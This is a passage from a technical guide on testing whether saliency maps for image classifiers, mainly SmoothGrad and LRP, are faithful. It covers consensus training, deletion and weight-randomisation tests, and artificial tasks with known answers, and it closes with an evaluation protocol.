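To see whether the explanations had become uninformative, the researchers added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one of them appeared among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time with ordinary training and 9.1% with consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. They conclude that consensus training doesn't corrupt the explanations.

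The results rule out a crude failure in which the methods agree on nonsense. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a network can learn to use a random feature by overfitting. If the ordinary network did this, the SmoothGrad explanations that highlighted the feature were correct. The drop from 43.1% might then have occurred because the new network ignores random features, not because SmoothGrad explains it more faithfully. The test also can't show whether the explanations rank the real features in the right order.

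Training for agreement also weakens agreement as evidence. In the Bayes example, if training makes both faithful and unfaithful maps agree 96% of the time, the probability of faithfulness stays at 0.60. Any gain applies to the new network, so it can't show that the original network's maps were right.

The best argument for consensus training is that it may produce a simpler network. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that higher values of λ made the networks closer to linear, and in a linear model the gradient describes the whole function. (Near-linearity wasn't enough by itself. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made the networks more linear but hardly improved agreement.)

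*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives this argument some theoretical support. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. It proves that a gradient at one point isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but is informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be low. So consensus training could make explanations more useful by simplifying the network. A developer who wants to claim this should measure the network's gradients and curvature, because agreement is only an indirect sign that they are low.

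### What a report can claim

Claims that use words like "confirm" or "validate" need evidence from changing the image or the network. The table gives wording for some typical results, assuming both maps explain the same class score.

| Result | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement, well above that for maps of different images | "Both methods highlight the horns, so the choice between them hardly changes which region stands out." | "Two independent methods confirm that the network uses the horns." |
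| High agreement that mostly disappears after accounting for edges | "Most of the agreement follows outlines in the photographs." | "The network recognises the animal by its outline." |
| Low agreement between plain SmoothGrad and LRP, with high repeatability | "The maps rank pixels differently, as sensitivity and contribution can." | "At least one of the maps is wrong." |
| Low agreement between SmoothGrad × input and LRP, with high repeatability | "The explanation depends on the method and its settings, and this comparison can't show which map is more faithful." | "LRP is unreliable on this network." |
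| Low agreement, with low repeatability | "Random error in SmoothGrad may explain the low agreement." | "The methods contradict each other." |
| Higher agreement after consensus training | "Explanations of the retrained network agree more often." | "Training made the explanations more faithful." |

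## Testing faithfulness directly

Agreement can't show whether either map is faithful, so each needs its own tests. A researcher can remove pixels from the image, randomise the network's weights, or use a task with a known answer. None of these tests is conclusive, and LRP does well on some and badly on others.

### The deletion test

The deletion test removes pixels in the order a map ranks them and records how the class score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues, who call the test pixel-flipping, give this procedure:

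1. Rank the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest.
2. Remove the top pixel by putting another value in its place.
3. Run the altered image through the network and record the class score.
4. Remove the next pixel without restoring the earlier ones, and continue down the ranking.
5. Plot the class score against the share of pixels removed.

The area under this curve summarizes the result in one number, and a smaller area means a faster fall. Removing one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so researchers usually remove pixels in groups. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues use 224 steps for images of this size, removing 224 pixels at each step.

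SmoothGrad × input is the right version to compare with LRP here. In the school bus example, removing the panel lowers the score more than removing the stripe does, but plain SmoothGrad ranks the stripe first, so it would do worse than LRP on this test even though its gradients are correct. Both maps should also keep their signs. If the signs are dropped, strong evidence against the class moves to the top of the ranking, and removing it raises the score.

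Samek and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with LRP, occlusion and integrated gradients, but not SmoothGrad. Removing pixels in the order ranked by any of the three methods lowered the class score much faster than removing them at random. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which they attribute to VGG-16's more explicit structure. VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps with standard pooling layers, whereas ResNet-50 uses convolutions that skip positions.

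The curve for integrated gradients fell by far the most steeply at first, then levelled off. In one photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the class score, though the dog still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues liken this image to an adversarial example, whose content clearly contradicts the network's output. Removing pixels in the order given by LRP or occlusion steadily erased the dog's visible features until no evidence for the class was left.

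They conclude that integrated gradients finds the pixels the network is most sensitive to but misses part of the relevant pattern. This criticism is fair if the user wants to know which parts of the dog the network recognises. But the network did react to those scattered pixels, so someone studying adversarial attacks could consider the map very faithful. SmoothGrad × input may behave the same way at low noise levels, where it keeps most of the gradient's fine fluctuations.

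Which map does better can also depend on where the test stops. Suppose removing pixels in map A's order lowers the score linearly from 1 to 0.3 over the first 10% of pixels, after which it stays at 0.3. With map B's order, the score falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 50%. A has the smaller area under the curve over the first 10% of pixels (0.065 against 0.09), but B has the smaller area over the whole curve (0.25 against 0.335). It's therefore better to show the curves than to report only the area.

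### Filling in the removed pixels

A network can't process an image with missing pixels, so the test has to replace the ones it removes. To avoid visible artefacts, Samek and colleagues used a simple inpainting algorithm, which estimates the missing values from the rest of the image. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random values, and found that the choice significantly affected the scores.

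The fill-in can itself affect the prediction. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* notes that a replaced patch may still influence the network through its shape and location. For example, black pixels in the shape of two horns may still look like horns. The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data, which Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, consider the reason such tests are unreliable. If the gazelle score falls after the test adds black dots to the photograph, the dots may be responsible rather than the loss of the gazelle.

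A less obvious problem arises when the fill-in resembles what the map misses. In the dry-grass example, both maps missed the grass because its colour was close to average. If the test fills in removed pixels with the average colour, removing the grass hardly changes the image, so the test wrongly supports both maps. Inpainting can fail here too, because it may replace grass with more grass. Repeating the test with a clearly different fill-in, such as black or a patch from another photograph, makes this mistake easier to detect.

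Retraining the network is the best-known remedy for the unfamiliar images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how much accuracy it lost. The new network has seen the replacement pixels during training, so a loss of accuracy should reflect missing information. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which use noisy copies of the image as SmoothGrad does. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

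But retraining tests a different network from the one the map explains. If the original network recognises gazelles by their horns, and a faithful map ranks the horns first, the retrained network can learn to use the face once the horns are removed. Accuracy then stays high and the faithful map appears to fail. Retraining measures whether the removed pixels hold information that the remaining pixels can't replace, which is useful for studying a dataset but less so for explaining a particular network. It also requires training a new network for every map and every share of pixels removed. For judging two maps of an existing network, the ordinary test with two fill-ins is more relevant and takes less computation.

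### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues used the weight-randomisation test on Inception v3. The researcher randomises the layer nearest the output, makes a new map, then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on to the bottom. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned in those layers.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in their experiments. Maps from Guided Backprop, a method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed when the upper layers did. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) also ran the test on SmoothGrad and report that the maps before and after randomisation did not correlate perfectly, which is a very weak standard for passing. Their tables of scores don't include LRP either, so they can't be used to compare it with SmoothGrad.

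LRP does worse on this test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that many methods that modify the gradient, including several LRP rules, produce maps that hardly depend on the later layers. The reason is easiest to see for LRP-β with β = 0, where a neuron passes down shares that are never negative and add up to one.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. The table shows how the relevance changes as it moves down through identical layers from two opposite starting points.

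| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first neuron | All relevance starts at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the relevance further, and after five layers the result is nearly the same wherever the relevance started. The later layers of a network determine where the relevance enters the earlier ones, so randomising the later layers would change this map by about 0.002 at most. The choice of class would make just as little difference, so the heatmap for "gazelle" would look almost the same as the heatmap for "lion".

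The problem can be milder in real networks than in this example. A neuron in a convolutional layer passes relevance only to nearby positions, so the map can still show roughly where the relevance entered, though it may not show which features mattered there. Many LRP maps also use other rules near the output. LRP-0 on a ReLU network avoids the problem entirely, because it equals gradient × input and its positive and negative shares can cancel.

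Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in their 2022 paper that the test is misleading. They noticed that it ranks methods very differently from tests that measure the effect on the network's output, and gave two reasons.

First, noisy maps score well on the test. A map of random numbers, redrawn each time, would change completely after every randomisation and get a perfect result. Noise also improves SmoothGrad's result. With a repeatability of 0.67, a drop in correlation from 1 to 0.67 after randomisation may come entirely from the noise, not the weights. The researcher should use the same noisy copies before and after randomisation, or compare the result with the repeatability instead of with 1.

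Their second reason is that a good map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are randomised. The lower layers keep their trained weights, and a channel with large activations is likely to contribute strongly to the output whatever the weights above it. For example, if one channel has an activation of 10, another has an activation of 1, and both weights are drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the first channel makes the larger contribution, ignoring sign, in 94% of draws. If that channel responds to the gazelle's outline, a faithful map of the randomised network will often highlight the outline too.

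In 2025, Binder and colleagues argued that LRP reacts weakly to randomisation because the limits they give for LRP-β values don't depend on the weights. Those limits explain why the values stay on a similar scale, but not why the same pixels keep ranking highest. For example, with β = 0, the two-pixel maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within the limits but rank the pixels in opposite orders. The mixing of relevance from layer to layer better explains a stable ranking.

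Binder, Weber and colleagues are right that the test can't rank methods, so SmoothGrad's larger reaction doesn't show that it is more faithful than LRP. But their reply doesn't solve the problem that Sixt and colleagues found. An LRP map that looks the same for every class can't explain why the network chose one class over another, even if it does well on a deletion test.

A more direct check compares the maps for two classes that both appear in the photograph, such as a dog and a cat, without changing the model's weights. Stassin and colleagues include a version that measures the distance between the map for the original class and the map for another class chosen at random. Some overlap is reasonable, because the model may use fur to recognize both animals. If the cat's map highlights the dog as strongly as the cat, the user should change the LRP rules before relying on the maps.

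### Tasks with known answers

The third approach is to build images in which only certain pixels can determine the label, train a network on them and check whether the map highlights those pixels. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, did this with artificial lesions. The network had to distinguish images with two round lesions, each 10 pixels across, from images with none. In one dataset the background was a cloudy random texture, and in the other it was a slice from a real brain scan.

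The networks averaged 98% accuracy on the texture and 94% on the scans. Budding and colleagues made maps for 200 test images, mostly with default settings, and compared them with the true positions of the lesions. The methods included the plain gradient, LRP-0 and LRP-αβ, but not SmoothGrad.

The plain gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds. LRP-0 did well on the brain scans but less well on the random texture. The lesions were identical in the two datasets, so the difference must come from the backgrounds or from what the networks learned on them. Part of the reason may be that LRP-0 multiplies by the image, which brings the background into its map, while the plain gradient does not. Both methods also falsely highlighted lesions in some images that had none, mostly brain scans.

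The results also depended on the measure. Almost every method had a high AUC, which is the probability that a random lesion pixel ranks above a random background pixel. But the two lesions cover only about 160 of the 26,880 pixels. If 1,300 background pixels ranked above every lesion pixel and the rest ranked below, the AUC would still be about 0.95. Budding and colleagues therefore trusted precision measures more, which are based on the share of highlighted pixels that belong to a lesion.

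### SmoothGrad and LRP on the same task

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested both SmoothGrad and LRP. They placed simple shapes on textured backgrounds and calculated each image's label from features such as how often a shape appeared, so they knew the true importance of every part of the image. The backgrounds were regular lines in the first dataset, a single wood texture in the second and 5,640 different textures in the third. The network made nearly perfect predictions on all three.

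The comparison covered 13 methods and used two measures. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to rearrange one map into the other, so a perfect match scores 0. The overlap is the share of the two maps' weight that falls in the same place, so a perfect match scores 1. The table gives the averages, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Background and measure | LRP | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
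|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, distance | 0.053 (2nd) | 0.074 (4th) | 0.270 (9th) |
| Lines, overlap | 0.099 (1st) | 0.061 (6th) | 0.027 (13th) |
| One texture, distance | 0.032 (joint 1st) | 0.056 (5th) | 0.322 (8th) |
| One texture, overlap | 0.094 (2nd) | 0.047 (5th) | 0.020 (9th) |
| Many textures, distance | 0.022 (2nd) | 0.030 (4th) | 0.249 (6th) |
| Many textures, overlap | 0.202 (2nd) | 0.119 (5th) | 0.025 (11th) |

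(The paper prints SmoothGrad's overlap rank on the single texture as fourth, but its score puts it ninth.)

LRP ranked first or second every time. Its overlap scores are still low in absolute terms. Even at its best, LRP put only a fifth of the weight in the right place. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that this measure is very sensitive to small values scattered over the background.

SmoothGrad did surprisingly badly, far worse than the plain gradient it averages. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the noise produced images outside the range the network could handle. They ran each method with its default settings, using either its original code or Captum, a widely used software library. Captum's default for SmoothGrad is only five noisy copies with σ = 1. If they used this default on pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise's standard deviation equaled the full pixel range, five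 to ten times the level that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against a properly tuned SmoothGrad, but a good reason to check default settings.

Bykov and colleagues found that smoothing helped rather than hurt. They pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that the background gave no clue to the digit, and set the SmoothGrad noise at 20% of the pixel range. They then measured the share of the heatmap's strongest pixels that fell inside a box around the digit, where a random map would score 0.25. Averaged over 256 test images, the plain gradient scored 0.73 and SmoothGrad scored 0.83. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used different images and a different measure, but the noise setting is a likely reason the two studies' results differ.

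### Why artificial results may not transfer

In these studies, we know how the labels depend on the image but not how the network uses the image, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two match. In the lesion data, every positive image has two lesions, so a network could reach perfect accuracy by finding only one. A faithful map would then highlight only that lesion and score lower on the test for missing the other.

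The networks are also simpler than most image classifiers. Samek and colleagues explain that the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. A small network may have little of the noise that SmoothGrad is meant to remove, so an artificial task may understate the benefit of smoothing on a deep network. The same task may overstate how well LRP works on a deep network, where relevance has more layers in which to mix.

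Photographs also contain many overlapping clues. A network can recognise a gazelle by its horns, legs, colour or surroundings, and several of these may be enough on their own. Images of simple shapes on a texture don't test whether a heatmap is faithful in such cases.

*Better Understanding Differences* comes closer to ordinary use by using grids of real photographs. In the test that disconnects the other cells from the class score, the researchers repeat one class in two cells. This exposes methods that highlight every object of that class, whether or not the network could have used it. SmoothGrad and LRP should both pass almost automatically, since neither gradients nor relevance can flow through a missing connection. The test is useful for finding software errors but can do little to separate these two methods.

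The paper reports that, on the grid test that leaves the connections in place, LRP can locate the right photograph better than all other methods, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. LRP's results also depended on the network's architecture. So even on real photographs, a good score for one LRP setting doesn't mean another will score well.

### When the tests disagree

Stassin and colleagues compared 14 evaluation metrics to see which rank explanation methods in the same order. They applied the metrics to nine methods, including SmoothGrad but not LRP, using 2,000 images from each of two datasets. Six metrics measure faithfulness, three measure how stable a map is under small changes to the image, three measure how simple it is, and two measure how it changes with random weights or a different class.

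The study treated two metrics as possibly redundant if their rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.9, meaning they put about 95% of all pairs of methods in the same order. On ImageNet, only two pairs of related metrics met this standard, one measuring simplicity and the other stability. No two faithfulness metrics did, even though they are supposed to measure the same property. A correlation below 0.9 can still be fairly high, so this doesn't mean that the metrics contradict each other. But a paper that reports only one faithfulness metric could well have ranked its methods differently with another.

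Bykov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on 250 ImageNet photographs. SmoothGrad scored higher on locating the object, at 0.69 against 0.55, but lower on sparseness, at 0.23 against 0.43. Sparseness is higher when a map concentrates its values in fewer pixels. Their faithfulness metric removes random groups of 32 pixels and correlates the drop in the output with the total attribution of those pixels. Both maps scored close to zero on it, at 0.03 for SmoothGrad and 0.02 for the plain gradient.

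The near-zero scores are probably due more to a weak test than to both maps being useless. Thirty-two pixels are less than 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image, so removing them may barely change the output. Bykov and colleagues also dropped the signs from the maps, which may have lowered the scores further.

The sharpest conflict for LRP is that it tends to do well on the deletion test, while many of its rules do badly on the weight-randomisation test. The two tests measure different things. A map can highlight the pixels that matter most to the output and still be nearly the same for every class, especially if the photograph shows only one object. Binder and colleagues therefore decline to name a best method, since the right choice depends on the purpose and on which trade-offs the user accepts.

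Stassin and colleagues also scored three dummy maps that don't depend on the network: random values, the output of an edge filter and a bright spot in the centre. Such maps are worth including in any comparison. If the bright spot beats both SmoothGrad and LRP on a deletion test, the test may mostly be measuring how well a map covers the middle of the photograph, where the subject usually is.

### A short protocol

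The deletion test should come first, because it uses the actual network and photographs and needs no retraining.

1. **Choose the images.** About 200 photographs is a reasonable start, none of which the researcher used to choose σ or the LRP rules. If the difference in area between the two maps has a standard deviation of 0.15 across images, detecting an average difference of 0.02 at two standard errors takes 225 images.
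2. **Run the deletion test.** Use SmoothGrad × input, LRP and the three dummy maps, each with two different fill-ins. With 224 steps per image, 200 images need about 450,000 forward passes, or roughly 17 minutes at the speed estimated earlier for VGG-16. A map passes if it lowers the class score faster than every dummy map with both fill-ins.
3. **Check the class and the weights.** On about 50 images, compare the maps for two different classes, then compare the original maps with those from a fully randomised network. This is a check for serious faults, so the size of the change shouldn't decide which method is better.
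4. **Plant a known cue if the decision is important.** Add a small mark to most training photographs of one class, retrain a copy of the network, and confirm that adding or removing the mark changes its prediction. Then check whether both maps highlight the mark. Confirming the effect first avoids the main weakness of artificial data, because it shows that the network really uses the cue.

If only one map passes, it is the better choice for this network. The other may still be fixable, so it's worth checking its repeatability, noise level or LRP rules before discarding it.

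If the two maps agree but both fail the faithfulness test, neither should serve as an explanation, however high their correlation. The likely cause is something that affects both maps, such as pixels with the value 0, the outlines in the photograph or the wrong class score. The next step is to cover whole regions of the image, including those that both maps leave blank, and record the class score. In the grass example, covering the grass with black or with sand would reveal what both heatmaps missed.

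If the maps disagree but both pass the faithfulness test, they may be highlighting different cues that are each enough for the prediction. You can check this by removing the pixels that only SmoothGrad × input ranks highly, then those that only LRP ranks highly, then both sets together. For example, if removing the horns or the face alone lowers the gazelle score by 5%, but removing both lowers it by 90%, the network can use either one, and the report should show both maps. If removing one set has a large effect and removing the other has almost none, the map that ranks the first set highly is the better guide to that photograph.
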